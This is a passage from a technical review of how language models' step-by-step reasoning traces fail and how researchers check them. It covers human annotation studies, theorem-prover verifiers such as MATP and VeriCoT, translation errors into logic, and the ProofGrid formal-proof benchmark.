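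L(y) = ∏ₜ ℓ(sₜ | D, s₁…sₜ₋₁),

so one unsound step is enough to make L zero. *Alignment*, A(y), is 1 if the trace pursues what the question asks for. *Closure*, C(y), is 1 if the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer for whatever target the trace pursued. A response is *globally sufficient* if it has both:

G(y) = A(y) · C(y).

The *local-global gap* consists of the responses with L(y) = 1 and G(y) = 0. This is nearly the same as structural failure, except that a response in the gap can have the right answer by luck. In the made-up traces about Ann's family, the wrong-question trace fails alignment and the wrong-answer trace fails closure.

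In one odd case, the open model Qwen3-8B was asked whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. It correctly found that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born before Holofcener, but then answered *Please Give*. The passages support all five steps, and the trace addresses the question asked. The response fails only at closure, because the final answer contradicts the model's own conclusion. More evidence or reasoning would not have helped, since the trace already contained the information needed to answer correctly.

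Chu and colleagues drew 1,300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, three collections whose questions require facts from several passages mixed in with irrelevant ones. Screeners kept only the 866 questions whose passages supported exactly one answer and whose reference answer matched it. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered all 866, giving 2,598 responses.

Two annotators from a pool of six independently labelled each response. They judged the steps and the alignment before they saw the submitted answer, and closure before they saw the correct answer. This is a good precaution, since readers who know that an answer is wrong will be tempted to find a bad step. A seventh annotator settled disagreements, which arose in about a third of responses and were usually about whether a step was sound. The annotators agreed on 95% of individual steps, but traces averaged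 between four and five substantive steps, and one disputed step was enough to send a trace to the seventh annotator.

By the final labels, 145 responses had every step right but still failed alignment or closure. They make up 46.3% of the 313 responses that failed either one, and they include some from every combination of model and collection. In 69 of them, the trace established the correct answer but the model submitted a different one, as with *Moonstruck*. Another 51 pursued the wrong target, and 25 stopped short or left out a needed premise. Thirteen of the 145 gave the right answer anyway, and the other 132 account for 27.3% of the 484 wrong answers.

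### Dividing the wrong answers

The 27.3% excludes wrong answers whose traces had both an unsound step and a global fault, but we can calculate how many there were from the published counts. Of the 313 responses that failed alignment or closure, 28 had the right answer, so 285 were wrong. Every step was sound in 132 of those, which leaves 153 with both kinds of fault. The other 199 wrong answers came from traces that passed alignment and closure, so the fault must be in a step.

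| Fault in the trace | Wrong answers | Share of 484 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound step only | 199 | 41.1% |
| Failed alignment or closure only | 132 | 27.3% |
| Both | 153 | 31.6% |

The figure of 199 assumes that no trace passed all three tests and still gave a wrong answer, which should be impossible if the evidence settles the question. A consistency check found six apparent cases, and the adjudicator reviewed them, so any error in the split should be small. The split also fits the full table of labels. Of the 371 responses with only unsound steps, 172 had correct answers, which leaves the 199 wrong ones. Of the 168 with faults of both kinds, 15 had correct answers.

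The global share of wrong answers is therefore 27% or 59%, depending on whether the 153 are counted as global. The counts do not show which fault caused the wrong answer. For instance, an early step might confuse two people with the same surname, and the rest of the trace would then be about the wrong person. An annotator would record both an unsound step and a failure of alignment, although correcting the step might also have corrected the alignment.

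The table of labels suggests that something like this is common. In 98 of the 134 closure failures, where the model submitted something its trace did not support, no step was unsound. But 139 of the 190 responses that pursued the wrong target also had an unsound step.

Of the 539 responses with an unsound step, 187 still gave the right answer. Most unsound steps misread the passages. Of 936 such steps, 42% stated a fact that the passages did not support, and 27% misjudged what the passages covered, for example by saying that they did not contain the answer when they did. Invalid inferences made up 21%, and errors in applying constraints, comparing or calculating made up the other 11%. A short logic puzzle with few premises gives a model much less to misread, so the local share could be quite different on such puzzles.

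The annotation rules are also debatable when a model gives up. If a trace wrongly says that the evidence is insufficient and the model then declines to answer, the rules mark a local fault. The trace can still pass on both alignment and closure, because it addressed the question and its claims support declining. One could equally say that the argument ended too early.

### Why checking claims against the evidence misses the gap

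Chu and colleagues evaluated RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, three tools that check generated text by comparing its claims with source documents. They set each tool's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of the reliable traces, those that passed all three tests. The best tool caught 40.8% of the traces with unsound steps but only 11.0% of the gap cases (16 of 145).

AlignScore checks only the steps, and in a gap case they are all supported, so it detects no error. RAGAS and VeriScore also receive the submitted answer, but this helps little. In the *Moonstruck* case, the answer is just a film title that appears in the passages. Even if a tool expanded the title into a full claim and found it false, that would be only one of several claims, and both tools score a response by the fraction of its claims that the evidence supports.

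Two other detectors test the global links directly, without seeing the evidence. One checks whether the trace matches the question. It caught 42.1% of gap cases, including two thirds of those with the wrong target. The other checks whether the trace establishes the answer. It caught 42.8% of gap cases, including 56.5% of those in which the model submitted a different answer from the one it had established. At these settings, each detector found about 60 gap cases but also raised up to 95 false alarms on reliable traces.

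The alignment detector caught 51.8% of the traces with unsound steps, more than any tool that had access to the evidence. That fits the overlap between wrong steps and wrong targets.

A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better. Given the annotators' guidelines, it identified 126 of the 145 gap cases and wrongly flagged 11 others. The comparison is not fair, because it also had the evidence and the correct answer, which a detector in actual use would not have. But the result does show that a model can apply these definitions quite reliably.

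### Training against the gap

Chu and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a training method called E-Closure, which uses pairs of examples that differ in one respect. If the evidence changes, the first step that depends on it should change; if the question changes, so should the trace; and if the trace changes, so should the answer. Training rewards the model for preferring the matching version in each direction.

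E-Closure training raised average accuracy from about 80% to 92.8%, but the share of responses with every step right and a wrong answer rose slightly, from 5.4% to 6.2%. Three other ways of fine-tuning on much the same data raised that share to between 10.4% and 11.6%, so E-Closure mainly avoided a side effect of fine-tuning.

Part of the increase comes from the definition. The gap includes only traces with no unsound step, and training raised the share of such traces from about 75% to 95%. As a fraction of locally sound traces, the gap barely changed, going from roughly 7% to 6.5%. This also affects any comparison between models. If a newer model makes fewer wrong steps but is otherwise the same, more of its wrong answers will count as purely global.

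### How comparable the two studies are

Both groups gave local errors priority, so a trace with a wrong step counted as local in 2024 and could not be in the gap in 2026, whatever else was wrong with it. Under that rule, the split between local and global was 78% to 22% in the 2024 study and 73% to 27% in the 2026 study. These global shares are minimums. The maximum global share is 59% for the 2026 data, but it can't be calculated for the 2024 data because the annotators stopped at the first wrong output and did not record whether the rest of the trace was also misdirected. For the same reason, the 63 local traces from 2024 may include both single slips and failures spread across the trace.

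The studies also classify some of the same mistakes differently. Copying the wrong sport into a comparison counted as a non-local error in Program Trace Prompting, but in the prose traces of Chu and colleagues, the resulting false statement would be an unsound step, which is a local error. Counting such errors as local would lower the 2024 figure of 22%, perhaps by a lot, since they were the most common kind.

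The prompts differ too. Program Trace Prompting shows the model a method for the task and tells the model to follow it, so a non-local error can mean that the model has not learned the method. That is a different problem from the one Saparov and He found, where the model had to choose its own steps from the premises and chose misleading ones. Chu and colleagues left the method to the model but switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode, and Ministral-3-8B has none, so their figures are for short traces from fairly small models. A reasoning model that rereads the question before answering might well avoid a mistake like the one about *Moonstruck*.

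Neither study covers much formal logic. The 2026 questions are mostly about people, places and films, and the 2024 collection has 30 traces on the validity of arguments, four of them with non-local errors. Wrong answers with no wrong step would be easier to count in formal problems, because a theorem prover can check every step without six annotators and an adjudicator.

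## Checking every step with a theorem prover

A theorem prover applies the same rules to every step, so it avoids the disagreements that arose among Chu and colleagues' annotators. Zheng and colleagues used one in their method, MATP (Multi-step Automatic Theorem Proving), to check 10,830 traces from ten models. But provers accept only formal logic, so a language model has to translate each trace first, and most of the method's failures come from that translation.

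### From prose to six classes

The model under test receives premises and a candidate conclusion. It writes its reasoning and then answers "True" (the conclusion follows from the premises) or "False" (the premises contradict it). MATP splits the reasoning into sentences and deletes hedged ones such as "Wren is not necessarily a gorpus". GPT-4o then translates the premises, the remaining sentences and the conclusion into first-order logic, all in one pass so that the same idea gets the same predicate throughout.

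The prover, Vampire, works by refutation. To prove that premises P entail a statement S, it adds the negation of S to P and searches for a contradiction. MATP has Vampire try to prove both S and its negation ¬S, and labels the step accordingly:

- True, if P proves S
- False, if P proves ¬S
- Unknown, if P proves neither.

Steps labelled False or Unknown both count as wrong.

These labels don't show whether the steps together form an argument, so MATP also checks for a *valid proof path*. It goes through the True steps in order and keeps each one that does not already follow from those it has kept. The trace has a proof path if the kept steps alone correctly settle the candidate conclusion. Combining this result with the submitted answer gives six classes.

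| Class | Answer | Steps | Proof path |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | right | all correct | yes |
| T2 | right | at least one wrong | yes |
| T3 | right | all correct | no |
| T4 | right | at least one wrong | no |
| F1 | wrong | all correct | not considered |
| F2 | wrong | at least one wrong | not considered |

The division between F1 and F2 matters most for telling local from global errors. An F1 trace reaches a wrong answer without a wrong step, so it is a structural failure. F2 mixes localised failures, spread failures, and traces that have a wrong step but would have failed anyway because they were directed at the wrong target.

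In a made-up example, the premises are that Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores, all carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The candidate conclusion, that Fae is not herbivorous, is true.

| Step in the trace | Label | Kept for the proof path? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fae is a cat. | True | Yes |
| 2. All cats are carnivores. | True | Yes |
| 3. Fae is a carnivore. | True | No, it follows from 1 and 2 |
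| 4. All carnivores are striped. | Unknown | No |
| 5. Fae is striped. | Unknown | No |
| 6. No carnivore is herbivorous. | True | Yes |

Steps 1, 2 and 6 prove that Fae is not herbivorous, so the trace contains a proof path. If the model answers "True", the trace is T2, because steps 4 and 5 are wrong but the proof doesn't use them. If the model wrongly answers "False", the trace is F2, or F1 if steps 4 and 5 are removed. If the trace stopped at step 3 and the model answered "True", it would be T3, because nothing in it would rule out a herbivorous carnivore.

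The F2 version also shows a limit of the classes. Its wrong answer contradicts what the trace establishes and is unrelated to its wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues use the proof-path test only to classify right answers. Running it on wrong answers too would reveal this mismatch. It would also separate F1 traces in which the model reached the right conclusion but submitted the other answer from those in which it never reached that conclusion.

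### How well the labels match human judgement

Zheng and colleagues took 384 four-hop problems from PrOntoQA-OOD and 344 five-hop problems from ProofWriter, a collection of small computer-generated sets of facts and rules. The other 355 problems came from FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural English about realistic subjects. Five of the ten models were general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and five were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

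To test the step labels, three of the researchers labelled every step in 600 traces by hand. They compared MATP with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which they prompted to judge the same steps without a prover. The scores below are macro-averaged F-scores in percent (unrelated to class F1).

| Checker | PrOntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
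| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

The gap probably exaggerates how many more steps MATP gets right. A macro average gives the True, False and Unknown labels equal weight, however rare they are. Suppose 200 steps are all True and a judge labels one of them Unknown. The judge scores almost 100% on True and zero on Unknown, so its average is about 50%. The same effect also lowers MATP's scores. MATP scores 100% on the PrOntoQA-OOD traces of eight models but only 55% on those of the larger Llama, although its translations of the premises were just as good.

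In a second, fairer experiment, Zheng and colleagues altered reference proofs from 200 PrOntoQA-OOD problems to make 50 traces of each class from T1 to T4, for example by inserting a negated premise or deleting key steps. MATP classified 99% of them correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%. In 19 of its 20 errors, DeepSeek-R1 misjudged whether the steps were enough to support the conclusion, so it was much better at judging single steps than whole arguments. The test set had no F1 or F2 traces, so the experiment does not directly measure how well MATP classifies traces with wrong answers.

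### What the ten models' traces looked like

On PrOntoQA-OOD, over 96% of DeepSeek-R1's traces were T1, meaning that every step was correct and there was a proof path. At most about 15 of the 384 problems fell into the other classes, which include both kinds of wrong answer. The general models gave about as many right answers, but their traces more often lacked a proof path, and Zheng and colleagues single out the smaller Llama for this. The similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar ability, because every candidate conclusion in this dataset is true, so a model that always answered "True" would score 100%.

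Harder material affected even reasoning models, and some of their right answers on ProofWriter came from incomplete or invalid arguments (T3 and T4). On FOLIO, every model had more traces with wrong steps, partly because MATP handles natural English less well and partly because the problems rely on background knowledge missing from the premises.

For F1 and F2, the paper's text gives examples but no percentages. In one F1 trace, GPT-4o reasoned correctly from "Bob is smart" to "Bob is green" to "Bob is white" and then submitted the wrong answer. In another, the smaller Llama got stuck repeating the premise "Every lorpus is a numpus". The first failure came after a finished argument and the second before the argument had begun, but both count as F1 because neither trace contains a false statement.

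A third example seems to be in the wrong class. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote that Fiona is quiet and quiet things are green, so Fiona must be green, but later concluded that she is not green. If the premises are consistent, they cannot prove both statements, so at least one step is wrong and the trace should be classified as F2.

The 96% figure also needs some care, because the proof-path test is weaker than its name suggests. When a trace states the correct conclusion as one of its steps, Vampire labels that step True because the premises entail it. MATP then either keeps the step or finds that the kept steps already imply it, and in both cases the trace has a proof path. Under the published algorithm, a trace consisting only of the line "Fae is not herbivorous" would be T1. The test does catch traces that never state or imply the conclusion. In one T3 trace, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether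 Fiona is not big, argued instead that Anne is big, and happened to give the right answer.

T1 therefore means that everything in the trace follows from the premises and that the trace contains or implies the right conclusion. It does not mean that the model showed how to reach that conclusion, and it allows irrelevant steps, including the valid but misleading ones that Saparov and He counted.

### One mistake, many wrong steps

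MATP checks every step against the original premises alone, so a local error can look like a widespread one. In the example about Fae, step 5 follows from the unsupported claim in step 4, but MATP labels both Unknown. This doesn't affect the boundary between F1 and F2, since one wrong step is enough for F2, but the number of wrong steps within F2 would be a poor measure of how many separate mistakes the model made.

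Suppositions, which proofs by contradiction need, are also hard to check. If GPT-4o translates one as an ordinary statement, Vampire will label it Unknown or False, and a correct proof will appear to contain a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues list support for reasoning other than forward entailment as future work.

Deleting hedged sentences can also hide a model's self-corrections. The filter searches for expressions such as "possible", "not necessarily" and "contradict", which also appear when models correct themselves. Suppose a model writes that Ann is Carl's mother, then that this contradicts the stated facts, and finally that she is his grandmother. The filter removes the middle sentence, leaving a wrong step followed by a right one, with no sign that the model withdrew the first.

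This matters most for reasoning models, which revise their work often. However, the prompt asked all the models to avoid unnecessary complexity and ambiguous language, and the examples from reasoning models are only a few sentences long. The 96% probably applies to the explanation that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after thinking, with most of its false starts gone.

MATP also uses the known answer to check its translations. If Vampire's result for the candidate conclusion differs from the dataset's answer, GPT-4o translates everything again, for up to three attempts. The method therefore works only on problems whose answers are already known. The comparison is a reasonable test of the translated premises and conclusion, since a garbled premise will usually break the proof, but it does not test the translation of the steps.

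In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o made the only error when it translated this as ∀x (Dog(x) → Pet(x)), which means that all dogs are pets. The premises do not support that, so Vampire labelled the step Unknown, and the trace was classified as T2 instead of T1.

### When every step has to pass

Zhou and colleagues also grade whole traces, but with a language model in place of a prover. Their framework, FineLogic, reports the share of traces in which every step has a given property:

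- *All valid*: each step follows from the premises it uses.
- *All relevant*: a later step uses each step's conclusion.
- *All atomic*: each step applies exactly one rule of inference.

GPT-4.1-mini judges validity and atomicity. On 200 steps that the researchers checked by hand, it was right over 98% of the time on both. But small error rates compound when every step has to pass. If the model wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, a flawless trace of 15 steps would pass only about 74% of the time.

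The table shows these measures alongside accuracy on FLD, a dataset of artificial deduction problems that take up to 19 steps. The first three rows are for models that saw worked examples in the prompt. The last two rows are for the small Llama after further training on about 12,700 solved problems from FLD and PrOntoQA, with solutions written either in English or in logical symbols. All figures are percentages.

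| Model | Accuracy on FLD | All valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.3 | 7.6 | 56.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on English proofs | 67.5 | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on symbolic proofs | 63.2 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

The models rank differently on each measure. DeepSeek-R1 gives the most correct answers, but a small model trained on English proofs is three times as likely to write a trace with no invalid step. That small model comes last on relevance, where GPT-4o comes first. The symbolic proofs, which take one small inference at a time, produced the best atomicity score.

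Training on reference proofs also teaches a model to state which facts each step uses. This makes the steps easier to extract and grade, so some of the measured improvement in validity may come from better formatting.

Zhou and colleagues' relevance measure can miss structural failures because it counts a step as relevant if a later step uses it. This is easier to check than Saparov and He's criterion, which compares each step with a reference proof, but a trace can move far from its target while each step still depends on the last. In the problem about whether Alex is hot, the useless step "Alex is a vumpus" would count as relevant because the model used it to conclude that Alex is a numpus.

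DeepSeek-R1 thus has a fully correct trace over 96% of the time by MATP's method and 13% of the time by FineLogic's. The FLD problems are longer and harder, which must explain some of the difference. MATP also accepts any statement that the premises entail, however the model arrived at it, while FineLogic checks whether the step follows from the particular facts the model used, so a true statement with a bad justification fails. A long trace also has many chances to fail. If each step independently had an 87% chance of being valid, only about 12% of 15-step traces would have no invalid step.

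### Steps that rely on unstated premises

Outside artificial puzzles, people leave many premises unstated. A prover will reject "Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023" unless some premise connects birth years with ages. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a checker that fills such gaps. VeriCoT tests each step against the premises and the steps already established. If the step does not follow, a language model proposes supporting premises from the source text or from common sense. In this example, it proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver then checks the step again, and a language model can be given a second prompt to assess whether the new premise is acceptable.

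A step can fail in three ways. It is *ungrounded* if no acceptable premises support it, a *contradiction* if it conflicts with what the trace has established, and *untranslatable* if the model cannot put it into logic. The first two are easy to confuse. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a premise about ages implies only that Charlie is at most 18. He could be 15 or younger and still satisfy it, so the claim "Charlie is at most 15" is ungrounded unless a further premise sets a minimum age. Feng and colleagues write that the claim would contradict the premise.

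VeriCoT also differs from MATP in how it treats steps that follow an error. Its published algorithm records an ungrounded step as an error but still adds it to the established statements, so later steps can build on it and pass. It would count one error in the trace about Fae's stripes, where MATP counts two. VeriCoT does not add contradictory steps, so later steps that depend on one may fail too.

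Feng and colleagues tested the method on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On ProofWriter, 45.2% of traces passed, compared with 3.3% when they switched off premise generation. Among the traces that passed, 94.1% had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all traces. Failing was much weaker evidence of a wrong answer, since about 61% of the traces that failed had the right answer.

From these figures, an estimated 2.7% of all ProofWriter traces passed every step but still gave a wrong answer. They made up about 11% of the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers was about 10% on a set of tax-law questions and 22% on biomedical questions. These shares are mostly lower than the 22% and 27% that human readers found in the studies of function calls and short texts. The true shares could be higher, because more than half the traces in every dataset failed VeriCoT's check, some of them only because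 of translation or missing premises. They could also be lower, because a bad step can pass if the language model generates a bad premise to support it.

*FoVer*, by Pei, Du and Jin (2025), handles unstated premises by listing them separately. A language model turns an argument into a short Python program that lists the stated claims, the definitions and any common knowledge the argument seems to need. The prover Z3 then checks whether these entail the conclusion. The program stops with an error if the common knowledge contradicts the claims, or if the model has listed the conclusion as common knowledge.

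With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator, adding the common knowledge raised accuracy on model-written answers to StrategyQA, a set of questions that need background facts, from 53.3% to 68.3%. It lowered accuracy on ProofWriter from 94.0% to 91.0%, because the rules there often conflict with real-world facts. On StrategyQA, asking Claude directly whether the reasoning was logical was more accurate, at 75.8%, than using the prover with or without the common knowledge. Many of the questions were so vague that the translations failed to run or left the conclusion undecided. On more concrete questions from MuSiQue, the prover was more accurate than direct judgement, at 78.3% compared with 64.2%. The prover's advantage therefore depends on how precisely the text can be translated into logic.

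Pei and colleagues also found mistakes in the datasets. ProofWriter labels some conclusions Unknown because its rules supposedly do not settle them, but Z3 could prove or disprove some of these. The researchers tested all the questions attached to each set of rules and found at least one wrong Unknown label in about a fifth of the sets. MATP avoids the problem by leaving out questions labelled Unknown, but the VeriCoT figures for ProofWriter may include some correct traces for questions the dataset had mislabelled.

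### Errors of translation

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, divide translation errors into syntactic and semantic ones. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the formal language, so the prover usually cannot run. A semantic error produces a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, which is more dangerous because the prover returns a definite verdict on a different problem.

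MATP failed to analyse 1.0% of traces on PrOntoQA-OOD, 1.2% on ProofWriter and 31.9% on FOLIO. For about 4% of the FOLIO traces, Vampire could not run on the translation. For another 28%, it ran, but its result differed from the dataset's answer on every attempt. Most of these failures were semantic errors, although Zheng and colleagues found several FOLIO problems whose official answers looked wrong. The FOLIO results therefore cover only the two thirds of traces whose problems were easiest to translate.

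Some of GPT-4o's errors were small slips of notation. In "If someone is smart and not kind then they are young", it closed the scope of "for all x" too early, so "x is young" fell outside it and no longer referred to the same person. It translated "or" as "and" in a list of possibilities for Alex, and it treated "either a plant or an animal" as allowing both. Other errors lost information. When it translated a sentence about a song by the boy band BtoB 4u, it kept that BtoB 4u recorded the song but left out that BtoB 4u is a boy band, which the proof needed. It also sometimes used two different predicates for the same idea, which breaks the link between premises that a reader would connect immediately.

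Some sentences have no single correct translation. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. In symbols, the two readings are

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x))).

In human audits, up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. A checker that compares each translation with a single official formula will therefore reject some good translations. A step can also be valid on one reading and invalid on another.

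Their own checker, FOL-Proof, uses a hand-built grammar of English, rather than a language model, to work out the possible readings of a sentence. It turns each reading into logic and uses Z3 to test whether the proposed translation is equivalent to any of them. It rejects a translation only after searching all the readings, and abstains if the sentence is too complicated. When FOL-Proof filtered the input to a reasoning program, the program correctly answered every problem on which FOL-Proof did not abstain, although most of the test problems came from artificial datasets such as ProofWriter and PrOntoQA.

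Checking each step also helps with repairs. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4o its whole failed translation and asked for another, the number of failures did not fall. Clark and Katz raised the repair rate from 4.8% to 22.8% by giving the language model specific feedback, and to 62.6% by showing it the closest acceptable reading.

Even a perfectly translated step may not pass. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026) used a solver to check each step against the premises and earlier verified conclusions while the model was still reasoning, and made the model redo steps that scored badly. Without this help, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of PrOntoQA problems correctly, but 64% of its steps did not pass the solver's checks. GPT-5-nano answered all of them correctly, but 11% of its steps did not pass. Gemini is unlikely to have reasoned badly in most of its steps on problems this simple. It more likely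 wrote them in a form that was harder to formalise.

On FOLIO, the method cut Gemini's unverified steps from 76% to 28%, but the model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.6%. Many of the rejected steps had evidently not harmed the answer. A model can avoid such false alarms by writing its steps in formal notation from the start, as in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), where each step names the premises and the rule it uses.

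## Formal proofs and errors that a model rejects when shown them alone

If a model writes its proof in a formal language, nobody has to translate it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took this approach in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks on which they tested 24 models. The models write proofs, look for the first error in existing proofs, or restore missing parts. A program checks the results, so no language model has to interpret or grade them.

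The drawback is that ProofGrid covers a narrower range of logic. Most of its tasks use propositional logic, in which letters such as A and B stand for whole sentences, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Propositional logic has no quantifiers and no names for objects, so "all cats are carnivores" would need a separate formula for each cat. The other three tasks use equational logic, whose axioms hold for every value of their variables but state only that two expressions are equal. ProofGrid can therefore test whether a model chains inferences correctly and keeps track of its assumptions, but not whether it confuses "all" with "some" or combines two family relations wrongly.

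### A proof in three lines

The main proof language, NDL, is small enough to explain in a prompt. Suppose A means "Fae is a cat", B means "Fae is a carnivore" and C means "Fae is a mammal". Premise 1 is A ==> B, premise 2 is B ==> C, and the goal is A ==> C, where the arrow means "if … then". This is a complete proof:

```
assume A {
  B BY mp on premise-1, A;
  C BY mp on premise-2, B
}
```

The first line supposes that Fae is a cat. Each line inside the braces gives a conclusion, the rule that produces it (here mp, for modus ponens) and the formulas the rule uses. The closing brace ends the supposition, and the whole block proves A ==> C. The checker keeps a list of what currently holds (the premises, any open suppositions and the results derived so far) and rejects any step that uses anything else. The braces also mark exactly which statements are only suppositions, which removes a difficulty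 that MATP had with proofs by contradiction.

Harder problems use an even simpler language with no named rules. Each step states that a formula follows from up to five others. A SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas all true, then looks for a case in which the cited formulas are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the step passes. The limit is five because OpenAI's models had tried to cite all the premises and prove the goal in one line.

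### Which errors count

A strict checker rejects an otherwise correct proof over a missing semicolon. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second, *instrumented* checker that repairs or ignores small slips. It adds missing braces, accepts "B and A" for "A and B", and lets a double negation pass. It also accepts the rule for extracting the left half of an "and" statement where the model needed the one for the right half. It stops at the first more serious error, such as a conclusion that does not follow.

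In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct strategy for proving a long conditional. NDL parses "P and Q and R" as "P and (Q and R)", but Gemini treated it as "(P and Q) and R" and extracted "P and Q" as the left half. The strict checker rejects the proof at that line, although the argument is sound.

Such slips are common. On 400 fairly easy problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% with the strict checker and 94% with the instrumented one. GPT-4.1 went from 23% to 35%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 26% to 49%. The average gain across the 24 models was 19 percentage points.

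The instrumented checker sorts the failures that remain into six types.

| First error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | The text breaks the grammar too badly to repair |
| Formula not available | A step uses something that is not a premise, an open supposition or an earlier result |
| Malformed rule application | A rule receives formulas of the wrong form |
| Malformed assumption | The model supposes an invented name, such as A_and_B, instead of a formula |
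| Wrong conclusion | A step or a whole proof establishes something other than what it should |
| Unbound identifier | The proof refers to a name that it never defined |

"Wrong conclusion" covers both a local error, in which a step's stated result differs from what its rule produces, and a global, structural error, in which every step is valid but the proof ends at the wrong goal.

### What a first error leaves out

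The checker stops at the first error in a proof, so its report doesn't show how many others follow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou read 30 of GPT-5's proofs that had failed with a parsing error and found that most also contained a logical error further on, so fixing the format alone would not have made those proofs correct.

They estimate that on 300 harder problems, Claude Opus 4.5 made about 1,659 logical errors and GPT-5.2 made about 138. The two models failed on similar numbers of problems, roughly 168 and 141, so Claude averaged about ten logical errors per failed proof and GPT-5.2 about one. Counting only the first error in each proof would have missed this difference. The averages suggest that Claude's errors are typically spread through a proof and GPT-5.2's are localised, but a few very bad proofs may account for many of the errors. Claude also wrote over three times as many lines.

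The label on a first error can be misleading too. OpenAI's o3 had more than three times as many parsing errors as logical ones on the harder problems, which is odd for a strong model. Many of the parsing errors were empty proofs, which o3 returned when it had given up or had wrongly concluded that the goal did not follow from the premises. An empty proof doesn't parse, so the checker records a formatting error even though o3 had failed to find an argument.

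### Results by task

The table gives the percentage of problems that six of the models solved on eight of the tasks. For proof writing, it uses the scores after small repairs. For proof checking, a model must also locate the error in a faulty proof.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs, easier problems | 99 | 98 | 99 | 94 | 49 | 35 |
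| Checking proofs, easier problems | 94 | 92 | 92 | 90 | 45 | 47 |
| Writing proofs, harder problems | 72 | 53 | 44 | 33 | 8 | 2 |
| Checking proofs, harder problems | 96 | 84 | 93 | 76 | 30 | 1 |
| Writing proofs with one rule and three axiom patterns | 71 | 39 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Checking equational proofs in full detail | 93 | 75 | 71 | 52 | 24 | 2 |
| Naming the equations behind every step | 79 | 94 | 70 | 78 | 35 | 7 |
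| Filling gaps in equational proofs | 82 | 61 | 41 | 40 | 6 | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were the newest models tested, so later models may well do better. GPT-4.1 scored 1% for checking harder proofs because it called nearly every proof wrong, although most of them were right.

Checking a proof is easier than writing one on the harder problems, but not on the easier ones. A checker can go through a proof one step at a time, but a writer has to search for the steps, which is difficult on the harder problems. Small error rates also add up over a proof. In the task of naming equations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 98% of individual steps but got every step right in only 79% of proofs.

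### Good plans and poor execution

As models get stronger, their first errors shift from format to logic. Weaker models often invent syntax or leave the body of a supposition empty. On the easier problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had no parsing errors left after the automatic repairs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that models first learn what a proof looks like, then how to follow the syntax, after which their reasoning becomes the limit. The trend is plausible, but the best models failed on only a handful of the 400 problems, too few to say much about their remaining errors. Grok 4 is an exception on the harder problems, where most of its first errors were still genuine parsing errors.

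They also conclude that models are often better at planning a proof than at carrying it out, roughly the reverse of what Saparov and He found in 2022. The effect of the repairs is good evidence for this, because a proof that passes after small corrections must already have had a sound plan connecting the premises to the goal. The repairs helped models with mid-range scores most. One version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 21% to 60%, while GPT-4o, the weakest model on this task, gained only five points because its proofs had deeper faults.

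Some proofs show insight. In more than a dozen of 70 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an abstract list of formulas as an encoding of a question about colouring a graph. In one of them, it found four points that were all connected to each other and based its proof on the fact that three colours could not be enough.

But the easier problems require little planning. Three quarters of them have at most three letters, and so at most eight combinations of true and false. Plans can also fail, as in one problem where GPT-5 had to prove "A and C" and the difficult part was proving A. It planned to derive A from the premise "not C, or A" by considering the two cases. The second case gives A immediately, but the first does not, and GPT-5 had no argument for that case. The checker reported that A was not available at a certain line. That looks like a local error, although the gap was in the plan.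 Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not count how many failed proofs had flawed plans, so it is unknown how typical this case is.

Planning becomes much harder when the main idea of the proof can't be found in any small group of premises. In one family of problems, a network's points are split into a left and a right group, and every connection runs between the groups. At least half of the connections at each left point must be selected, and at most half at each right point. The contradiction appears only when one counts across the whole network, but the premises are small formulas that never mention counting. Every model solved fewer than 40% of these problems. It is therefore fairly safe to say that models plan well on the easier problems, but doubtful that they do on the hardest ones.

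### Rejecting one's own steps

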